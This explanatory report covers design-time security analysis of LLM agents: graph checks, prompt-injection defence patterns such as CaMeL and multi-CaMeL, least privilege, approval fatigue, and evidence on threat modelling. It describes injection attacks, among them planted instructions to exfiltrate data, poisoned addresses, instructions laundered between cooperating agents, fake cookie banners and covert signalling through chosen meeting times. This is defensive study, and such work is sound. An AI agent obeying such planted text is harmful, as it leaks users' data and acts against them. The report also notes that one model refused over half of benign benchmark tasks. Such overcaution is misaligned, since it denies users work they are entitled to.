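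Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 projects from GitHub and found matches in 238, or 4.4%. Most of these could send data outside, and others could read or change files, query databases or run commands. The median project took 14 seconds to analyze. The GitHub projects are better evidence about real agents than Agentproof's 18 workflows because people outside the research team wrote them. However, public projects may differ from the agents companies run privately.

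To check the results, two of the researchers read the code behind 100 of the reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, data could flow from the prompt to the tool, but AgentFlow had treated the tool as more dangerous than it was. Some of these tools could only read from a database, and five were restricted calculators. The researchers also read the code of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reports, and found that AgentFlow had missed a risk in nine. It had trouble with tools that developers had wrapped in their own code or attached while the program was running.

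*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates why a path to a dangerous tool may be harmless. Its example has three tools that all run commands on a computer. The first runs whatever the agent supplies, the second replaces the agent's text with a fixed command, and the third accepts only commands on an approved list. A search for the dangerous operation alone would not distinguish between them.

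Cui's analyser found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 67 collections of agent code. It found signs that outside input could influence 41% of them and signs of a safeguard for 13%. Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours in working software. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards made the other 20 acceptable under the conditions of the test. The 22 weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms, but they suggest that a team should expect a lot of checking after running such an analyser.

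### Running the checks before there is code

Agentproof and AgentFlow both read framework code, so as published they run slightly too late for design-time analysis. But the checks themselves need much less than code, since the gate search on the calendar agent used only a table of nodes and arrows, which a team could write on the first day.

One solution is to write a skeleton of the workflow in a framework, with all the steps and arrows but nothing inside the steps. Agentproof could probably read the skeleton, since Xavier and colleagues tested their graph-reading software on similar stand-ins.

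Another is to write the design in a format that software can read. Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025), in *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)*, present one from the software company Oracle. An Agent Spec file describes an agent's parts in structured text and contains no executable code. It has most of what the checks need:

| What the checks need | What Agent Spec has |
|---|---|
| Entry and exit | Start and end nodes |
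| Model, tool and router nodes | Nodes for calling a model, running a tool and branching |
| Human node | A node that pauses for the user's input |
| Permitted order of steps | Control-flow arrows |
| Movement of data | Separate data-flow arrows |

Software can already check an Agent Spec file for simple mistakes, such as a workflow with no start node. An adapter also turns these files into LangGraph workflows, which Agentproof can read, so a team might be able to use Agentproof on Agent Spec files without writing a new checker.

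*AgentSPEX* (2026) offers a similar format for people who don't program. Because each workflow is a short text file, a reviewer can compare two versions line by line. The calendar agent's urgent branch would show up as a new line, and the reviewer could ask about it before anyone built it.

The team still has to decide which tools are sensitive, and it usually can't tell from the tools' descriptions. Of the 1,856 MCP tools in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 325 used the optional annotations, and only 7% had descriptions with any security information. Labelling three tools by hand takes a minute, but labelling hundreds could take longer than the rest of the analysis.

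A language model could write the graph and the rules from the ordinary design document, but someone who knows the design should read them before relying on the checker's result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model and planning problems aren't workflows, so current models may do much better on this job. The kind of error matters more than the rate, because a checker will pass a design that satisfies a grammatically valid rule, even if the rule means the wrong thing.

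*Lean4Agent* (2026) records the connections between an agent's steps and what must be true before and after each one. A proof checker confirms that these conditions are consistent from step to step. This check can run before deployment, but it assumes that the model does what each step requires.

### Agents that choose their own steps

These checks work best when developers set the order of steps in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls systems built this way workflows, and reserves the word "agents" for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. The original calendar agent is an agent in this sense. Its graph has the model in the middle, with arrows to and from the user and each of the three tools.

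If the team deletes the user from this graph and searches from the entry, it finds all three tools one step from the model. Every ordering rule that restricts the tools fails too, because the model can call them in any order. The graph permits all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of ten calls. These results are correct, but they would be the same for any agent free to use these tools, so the team learns very little about its own design.

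An instruction in the system prompt doesn't change this. Even if the developer wrote "always ask the user before sending an email" and the model nearly always follows it, the graph still has an arrow from the model straight to `send_email`.

Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested the extreme case, in which every subtask can lead to every other and to itself. A task with n subtasks then has n² arrows, or 81 for nine subtasks. This freedom helped in simulated household tasks, where the agent had to search for things and recover from wrong guesses. In crafting tasks, where each item required others that the agent had to make first, it often just added overhead. These experiments used small models, but they suggest that some agents could follow a fixed order without losing much. Resolving a calendar clash looks like a task that suits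 a fixed order, since the agent always has to find the clash before proposing a time, and get an answer before moving anything.

Dantas and colleagues point out, however, that most deployed agents make their plans while running, in response to what they find, and that checkers for fixed graphs can't verify those plans. For such agents, it is more useful to look for dangerous combinations of tools than for steps in a bad order. The tool graph described earlier does this, and so does toxic flow analysis, which looks for unsafe data paths such as those in the lethal trifecta. Invariant Labs announced a preview of the method in its MCP scanner in *Toxic flow analysis*. Thoughtworks considered the method promising but at an early stage in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025).

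The gate check can still be useful for an agent that chooses the order of its own steps, if the gate is built into the tool. Suppose ordinary code holds every call to `send_email` until the user approves it. The only arrow into `send_email` then comes from a human node, so when the algorithm deletes that node, no path reaches the tool, whatever order the model chooses.

A team can also confine the model's freedom to one part of the workflow. In the calendar agent's Propose step, the model could call `list_events` any number of times and consider as many new times as needed, but it would have no other tools. The two tools that change things or contact people would come only after Ask user. The algorithm can treat the whole Propose step as a single node, and nothing the model does inside it affects the result of the gate check.

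## Which designs limit harm whatever the model outputs?

If ordinary code holds every email until the user approves it, an attacker who has taken over the model still can't send one without that approval. A team can apply the same idea to the whole agent by assuming that the model will sometimes produce the worst possible output, and arranging the tools, data and permissions so that this output can't cause the worst outcomes.

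The alternative, relying on a model or a filter to recognise attacks, has done badly against attackers who know how the defence works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes an earlier study of twelve published defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to the defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

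Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs. A team can use Meta's Rule of Two to identify which combinations of properties to avoid, and these patterns to build an agent that can still act after reading untrusted text.

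### The six patterns

| Pattern | How it works | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results influencing the model | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside text | Outside text adding a tool call | The agent can't change its plan |
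| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document affecting how the agent treats another | The job has to split into independent pieces |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Outside text reaching the model that has the tools | The planning model works without seeing the data |
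| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses tool-less models to read text | Any step that isn't in the program | The program has to anticipate what might happen |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Instructions in the prompt affecting the answer | The answer can't reflect details of the prompt |

An action-selector could run a customer service chatbot that only sends customers a link to their last order or to the page for changing a password. The model only has to pick the link the customer wants.

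The plan-then-execute pattern is more permissive. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans to read today's calendar and then email John. Hidden text in a calendar entry can't add another call or recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. The pattern can also fail if the plan contains powerful tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans to search for files and move them. An injection could make it search for sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive while still following the plan.

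Map-reduce limits each document's influence. If an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate model call can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who plants a malicious file can then get that file sent to the accounts department, which they could also do by making it look like an invoice, but they can't use it to make the agent send other files.

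The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, pairs a planning model with a quarantined model that has no tools. For example, the quarantined model might find an email address in a web page. Ordinary software stores the address under a name such as `$VAR`, and the planning model can issue an instruction to send a message to `$VAR` without receiving the address. Code-then-execute extends this arrangement to a complete program.

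Context-minimisation deals with hostile users. Someone asking a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might include instructions to offer a huge discount. The system can turn the request into a database search, delete the request and have the model write its reply from the search results alone.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, which researchers led by Edoardo Debenedetti presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an agent that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him the message "Meeting at 3pm". It works as follows:

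1. The planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no messages from the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them in a variable that the planning model can't read.
3. The program passes the messages to a quarantined model and asks for Bob's address in a fixed format.
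4. The interpreter tags the answer with its sources and with the people who may read it. These tags are labels of the kind used in information flow control.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags and then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward every private file. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it has no tools, and the program has no step for forwarding files. The attacker does better by posting a false address for Bob. The program then runs as planned and sends the message to the wrong person, unless a policy blocks recipients whose addresses came from untrusted messages. That policy would also block Bob's real address if it came from the same channel, so a team has to decide whether to give up sending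 to addresses found there or let the user confirm them.

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents do office, banking, chat and travel tasks while reading data that contains planted instructions. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. The undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than lighter defences because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls.

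### What CaMeL's successors add

CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, so it can detect a violation late. Nikolaou and colleagues consider a security agent that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only when the program tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT translates the program into a graph and searches its paths before any tool runs, much like the workflow checks in the previous section. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives it to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. The search handles loops conservatively, so it can reject some safe programs.

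Another successor deals with teams of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated this text as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a new program that included the attacker's email address.

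Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it is another case of safe parts forming an unsafe system. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels for communicating with each other, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel.

They tested it by dividing AgentDojo's tasks among teams of agents. The table gives the results for four of their five models, with task completion measured when there was no attack:

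| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |

Fable 5's completion rates exclude the 52 of 97 tasks that it refused even without an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks.

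The GPT-5.5 row weakens the case for CaMeL, which lowered task completion by 20.6 percentage points with no measurable gain in security, because none of the 949 attacks worked on the undefended agents either. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. The reason to use the architecture is therefore to guard against attacks that aren't in the benchmark. Whether that justifies completing fewer tasks depends on how much harm a successful attack would do, which a team can estimate at the design stage.

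The protection also depends on the interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the one they reuse from CaMeL can miss some indirect influences. For example, a program might set a variable to one of two trusted values depending on the content of an untrusted message. The interpreter can still tag the result as trusted, even though the attacker chose it.

### Redesigning the calendar agent

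In the code-then-execute pattern, a model normally writes a new program for each request. The calendar agent does the same job every time, so its team can write the program once and review it before building anything else:

```
events = list_events()
clash = find_clash(events)          # stop if there is none
slots = free_slots(events)
event, slot = quarantined_model(clash, slots)
check that event is in clash and slot is in slots
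if user_approves(event, slot):
    update_event(event, slot)
    send_email(attendees(event), new_time_message(slot))
```

The model reads the two clashing events and returns two values, the event to move and the free time to move it to. Ordinary code does everything else. `update_event` can change only the start and end times, and the email is a fixed sentence containing the new time.

Assume that the ordinary code works as written and that the model can affect the run only through those two values. The team can then guarantee the following, whatever the model returns:

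- Each run moves at most one event, which is one of the two that clash, and moves it to a free time.
- Nothing moves until the user has approved that event and that time.
- Only the moved event's attendees get an email, and the email contains nothing but the fixed sentence and the new time.

The title of the medical appointment can't appear in an email, and an outsider can't use the agent to read the calendar's text. The agent also can't skip notifying people after moving a meeting, because the program makes both calls.

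The model can still choose badly under this guarantee. It might move a job interview to make room for a routine meeting, either by mistake or because someone put an instruction to do so in the meeting's description. Both events are part of the clash, so the program permits the move, and only the user can stop it.

Permitted fields can also carry harmful text. An email with only the text "The meeting is now at 3 pm" would confuse someone with four meetings that day, so the team will probably want to add the meeting's title and location. If an outsider created the meeting, the outsider wrote those fields. The location could be a link to a fake login page, and the agent would then send that link to everyone at the meeting in the user's name.

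Even the time can reveal something. An outsider could send an invitation that clashes with a private event and includes hidden instructions to choose the new time according to what the private event is about. With 16 free times to choose from, the choice can carry

log₂ 16 = 4 bits

which is enough to answer four yes-or-no questions. The user would see only a proposal to move a meeting to an ordinary time. The team could prevent this by hiding the text of private events from the model, but the model would then have more trouble judging which event matters more.

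Finally, the software enforces whatever rule the team wrote, including a bad one. Suppose the team decides to skip the approval when an event has no other attendees, reasoning that nobody else is affected. A stranger's invitation could then make the agent move the user's medical appointment without asking, and the user might miss it. The tags in a system like CaMeL can also be wrong. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but users sometimes paste in text from elsewhere. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* notes that in one deployed system a forgotten label counts as "trusted".

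### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs, limits harm without requiring a special architecture. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and preferably less. In their example of a booking assistant, limiting the agent to the user's own access stops a user from asking about a colleague's reservations, but it doesn't stop an injection in the description of one of the user's own calendar events. Removing the agent's access to descriptions stops that injection, and the agent loses little useful information if it only needs to know which times are free.

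Tools can do more than their names imply. The standard command `find` searches for files, but it can also run programs on the files it finds, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a tool that can only search.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports a test of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written rules about what the agent may do. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, written with the defence in mind, succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. The evidence is modest because the test used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only one kind of adaptive attack. The attacks that still worked presumably used calls that the rules allowed.

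A team can also remove privileges partway through a task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses this with computer-checked proofs. It compares an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and restrictions but whose model never obeys outside text. The agent passes if an injection can reveal only what an attacker could also learn from the twin. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The agent passes if an injection makes it send the calendar, because a genuine request would have revealed the same thing, but it fails if an injection makes it add a password-reset code.

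Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan passes if, by the time it first reads untrusted data, it has permanently lost every tool an injection could call. If it still has `send_email` after reading an untrusted email and then a secret, an injection in the email could make it send the secret. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys.

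This method doesn't work for a tool that an agent needs for replying to what it reads. The calendar agent must read events before it emails anyone, so losing `send_email` at the first read would make it useless. Dongol's test wouldn't reveal the problem, because an agent that can't do anything passes automatically, so a team has to check separately that the agent can still finish its job.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a sandbox, such as an environment without network access, for an agent that writes and runs Python code to analyse a database. The sandbox keeps bad code away from other systems, but it can have flaws, and the agent can still reveal private data in its answer to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

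### Human gates and approval fatigue

An approval gate limits harm only if people pay attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The experiment in which only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command is stronger evidence. Testers also refused less often as they tired. According to the website Hyrax, they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

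A designer should therefore count the user approvals a design requires. Resolving one clash with five attendees takes one approval in the program above, but it would take seven if the calendar agent needed approval for every tool call: one to list the events, one to move a meeting and five to send emails.

An approval limits harm more when it covers a specific message than when it covers the email tool in general. Dongol considers an agent that needs a new approval for each email. If the approval covers the tool, a hijacked model can use it up by sending private data to the attacker, and the reply that the user agreed to never goes out. If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, the software refuses the attacker's message. The calendar program asks the user to approve a specific event and time for the same reason.

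People may also pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they notice danger, because developers often reject a plan when they want something done differently. This favors designs that commit to a plan in advance, since they can show the user the whole plan before the agent acts.

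Some attacks would get past even a careful reader. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention emails that hide stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen. A fixed template prevents this, but a confirmation button doesn't. They also point out that reviewing an email is much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop, so the same confirmation step may work in one version of a product and fail in another.

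Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by making auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans. But auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, so a team that uses it also needs limits on what a missed command could do.

### Do safe designs remove the point of an agent?

People build agents so that software can handle situations nobody planned for, and there is good evidence that fixing the plan in advance often removes that ability. In most of the tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues' protected agents failed, the plan turned out to be incomplete. An ordinary agent can read a result and add a step if one is needed, while a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program.

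Defences reduce task completion more when tasks are less predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks designed to require more adaptation than AgentDojo's. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed around half the tasks on both benchmarks while under attack. Every defence added to GPT-4o sharply reduced that rate on the new tasks.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are an even harder case, because almost every click depends on what has just appeared. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write a complete program in advance, with branches for events such as cookie banners and failed clicks. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The researchers say this design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure counts a task as done if any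 of five attempts succeeded, and the rate for a single attempt was 28%.

The extra branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent without adding steps to the program. Foerster and colleagues drew a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program had a branch for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's website.

These results are a strong argument against using fixed plans for general-purpose assistants today. They matter much less for an agent like the calendar agent, whose steps always come in the same order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly take the view that in a broader email and calendar assistant, the order of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. A team can test this on its own design by listing the tasks it expects and identifying which would require the agent to take new instructions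 from something it reads.

Better models lose less performance, but the loss varies by model and task. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested industrial maintenance tasks, where GPT-5.5 lost 8 points under multi-CaMeL and Fable 5 lost 20.5. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 lost more than Fable 5. Across both benchmarks, these two models lost about 7 to 21 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 33 on one and 54 on the other.

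*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that such comparisons are unfair to the safer designs because they credit an undefended agent with tasks that, in practice, it could complete only by asking a person to approve each important action. The Microsoft-led team therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents finished without any approval. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% and the team's own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia tracks which data is untrusted and asks for approval only when an action might break a rule. On this measure, stricter security lets the agent do more on its own. The argument assumes that the ordinary agent has to ask, so it is much weaker for a team that already lets software approve most actions.

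Isolation can help an agent complete more tasks when attackers are present. In a test on a simulated GitLab website containing injections, Prudentia completed 85.4% of tasks with OpenAI's o1 model, while an ordinary agent completed 62.5%. The injected text often confused the ordinary agent, but Prudentia's planning model never saw it.

Some useful jobs still don't fit any fixed plan. If a user says "do everything on the to-do list in this email", the agent can't plan its steps until it has read the email. Prudentia can show the user the email and ask whether to trust it. If the list has ten items, one approval then covers them all, whereas an agent that read the email without this step would need ten approvals. The user has to read the email carefully before approving it, because the agent will then follow any instruction in it.

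## Does early analysis work?

Teams that review a design before coding usually hope to make repairs cheaper and to find threats they would otherwise have missed. Some also hope a language model can do most of the review. Researchers have tested all three hopes, with mixed results. The evidence on repair costs and human reviewers comes from conventional software, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

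### The cost of fixing things late

Many engineers believe that a mistake costs far more to fix the later they find it, often 100 times more. The usual explanation is that once the code is written, changing one sentence of the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, the tests and the manual. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the belief through the literature and found that nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm. Boehm, a software engineer, reported the effect in 1976 and charted it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His curve rises about 100-fold before delivery for large projects but is much flatter for small ones.

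Boehm based the curve on projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards. The original studies didn't publish their data points, and some left it unclear whether "cost" meant money or hours of work.

People often credit the 100-times figure to an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, a programmer, looked for the original study and found no data behind the figure. He concluded that the institute was an internal training programme. IBM participants at a workshop on software defects did report a similar ratio, 117 to 1 for large projects, but Menzies and colleagues couldn't check it because the organisers published no raw data.

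Repetition has made the evidence look stronger than it is. A 2004 report on NASA projects has a table of nine sets of figures, supposedly from studies of what errors cost. According to Menzies and colleagues, only Boehm's figures came from real project data. Four sets were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and the most dramatic, a 1,000-fold rise in cost, had no stated source.

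Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had recorded when each defect entered the project, when they removed it and how long the work took. The table gives the median minutes per defect, including the time to find the defect and check the repair.

| Where the mistake began | Fixed in a review at that stage | Fixed in unit testing | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
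|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The largest increase here is from 13 to 33 minutes, about 2.5 times, and even that wasn't statistically significant. The only significant increase in the study was for mistakes made during planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. Slow repairs showed a similar pattern, with the 90th percentile for requirements mistakes rising from 42 minutes to 126.

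These results are good evidence against a general law, but they don't cover every case that matters for agents. The records stop before delivery, so they leave out flaws that customers or attackers find later. Half the projects lasted about two months or less. All followed a disciplined method, developed by the employer of two of the researchers, with reviews at every stage. The study also doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the repairs were changes to documentation. Flaws in a system's basic architecture could be rare but very expensive, and neither a median nor a 90th percentile would reveal them. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may still hold in very large systems.

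For an agent, preventing harm that can't be undone is a better argument for early analysis than saving repair time. A rule that keeps private events out of the calendar agent's emails might take an hour to add, whether before or after launch. But if the team adds it after launch, a colleague may already have read about the medical appointment.

### How many threats do people find?

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well people use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. Over three years, they gave 57 master's students the design of an online newspaper system. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. Each team drew a data flow diagram, went through Microsoft's catalogue of ready-made threats and wrote up the ones that applied. Two of the researchers judged the reports independently and disagreed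 about fewer than 4% of the threats.

They used two measures:

precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats that apply

On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), but each team found only 36% of the real threats (recall). The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of work, or 0.9 if the time they spent writing up the threats is included.

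In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 parts, up from 14, and they found 0.5 correct threats per hour, with 76% precision and 31% recall. Four teams are too few to establish that the added complexity slowed them down, but recall was low for this design as well as the simpler one.

Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Without the best team, average recall would have been about 29%. Teams that spent longer on the task didn't find more threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. A team therefore can't tell whether its list is complete from how long it spent or how easy the work felt.

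The teams missed denial-of-service threats most often, overlooking almost three times as many as they found. Scandariato and colleagues looked for specific threats that every team had missed but found none. They thought the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the teams. For repudiation, the teams reported about as many wrong threats as correct ones, often because their descriptions were too vague to show how an attack would work.

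Professionals might do better than students, but they often have less training. These students had three lectures that included STRIDE, while Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training.

Changing the procedure may not help much. Some analysts apply STRIDE to each part of the diagram, and others apply it to each interaction between parts. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) found no significant difference between them in precision or in correct threats found per hour. With both variants, people found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of the other four kinds.

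Some evidence suggests that even an incomplete analysis improves a design. In the third year of the newspaper study, the teams wrote security requirements both before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four assumed that the system would know who its users were, although their instructions told them to cover this. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expired and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real newspaper site. No team repeated the exercise without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same system a second time.

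Evidence from workplaces is scarcer. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that few studies examine how organisations use threat modelling. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) reports one such study at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. The researchers taught 25 staff a structured method of threat modelling, and 30 days later 20 of them were still using it regularly without prompting. Over 120 days, defences the staff had designed blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and dealt with three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers.

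These are real benefits that a classroom study can't measure. But this study had no comparison group, so some of the attacks might have failed anyway. The staff were also protecting an organisation that was already running, so the results support threat modelling in general more than they support doing it before anyone writes code.

The classroom figures allow a rough check on whether cheaper repairs alone could pay for the analysis. The ten teams spent an average of 25 hours each, or 1,500 minutes. In the data from Menzies and colleagues, fixing a requirements mistake early instead of in integration testing saved 33 − 13 = 20 minutes. A team would have to find

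1,500 ÷ 20 = 75

such mistakes to recover its time, and the average team found 21 correct threats. If late repairs really took 100 times as long, each early fix would save 1,287 minutes, and two would be enough. The comparison is crude because a threat isn't the same thing as a defect. Still, anyone who justifies a design review by the cost of repairs is relying heavily on a ratio that nobody can trace to good data. It seems safer to justify the review by the incidents it might prevent, because one serious leak could easily cost more than 25 hours.

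All of these studies concern conventional software. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested threat-modelling methods on a system that included a language model, but they didn't measure whether the analysis made the finished product safer. None of these researchers ran a controlled experiment on agents. Researchers could run one by giving several teams the same specification, having half of them analyse the design before coding, and then attacking all the finished agents.

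### Can a language model do the analysis?

Part of the students' problem seems to have been that they tired of long checklists, which a language model doesn't do. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) tested how well five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned six known threats to 5G phone networks to STRIDE's six categories. A threat can belong to several categories, so the task involves 36 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers took the answer key from their own earlier work and acknowledge that other classifications are possible.

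The best model matched the answer key on 72% of decisions, averaged over four ways of prompting. Average accuracy rose from 63% with a plain prompt to 71% when the models had worked examples and internet access. Some of that improvement probably came from copying, because one of the four examples was nearly the same as one of the six test threats and had identical labels.

The models' most important error was identifying only the first consequence of an attack. They labelled eavesdropping as information disclosure, but almost never added that an attacker could replay the intercepted traffic, which would also involve spoofing and tampering. Many of the most important agent attacks have several steps, so this weakness would be serious in a design review.

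Other errors are more debatable. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that phones register with. Every model labeled this spoofing, but the answer key lists only information disclosure, because the researchers classified the threat by what the phone's user loses. Spoofing seems a reasonable label for impersonation, so the accuracy figure partly measures whether a model's labels match the researchers' point of view.

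*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested whether extra training on telecommunications or security documents helps small language models with threat modelling. It compared eight models from the Llama family on the same six threats, in 52 combinations of model, prompt and settings. The extra training didn't help consistently, and the best result came from a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters.

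They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Each model's score was 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of categories the model correctly chose, FP is the number it wrongly chose and FN is the number it missed. The score was then reduced in proportion to the share of unusable answers. The best model had 11 correct choices, 7 wrong ones and 3 misses, with no unusable answers, so it scored 22 ÷ 32 = 68.75%.

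That looks less impressive when compared with answers that require no knowledge of security. Of the 36 decisions in the answer key, 14 are "yes" and 22 are "no".

| Answer | Decisions that match the key | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "No" to everything | 22 of 36 (61%) | 0% |
| "Yes" to everything | 14 of 36 (39%) | 56% |
| Best of the 52 combinations | 26 of 36 (72%) | 69% |

Only 8 of the 52 combinations scored higher than 56%, the score a rule would get by putting every threat in every category. The 72% from the 2025 test is just 11 percentage points above the 61% that a program could get by always answering "no".

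The small models also produced many unusable answers, 70% in the worst combination. They invented categories, wrote code, or described a threat as spoofing and then labelled it tampering. None ever replied that it couldn't decide. Pourhanifeh and colleagues concluded that these models shouldn't do threat modelling on their own.

These numbers are a poor guide to what current models can do. The 2025 test used models that their developers have since replaced, and the 2026 study deliberately used small ones. Both tests also left out finding the threats, which is the hardest part of the job. A person had already found each threat, and the models only had to classify it.

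### Reading a diagram

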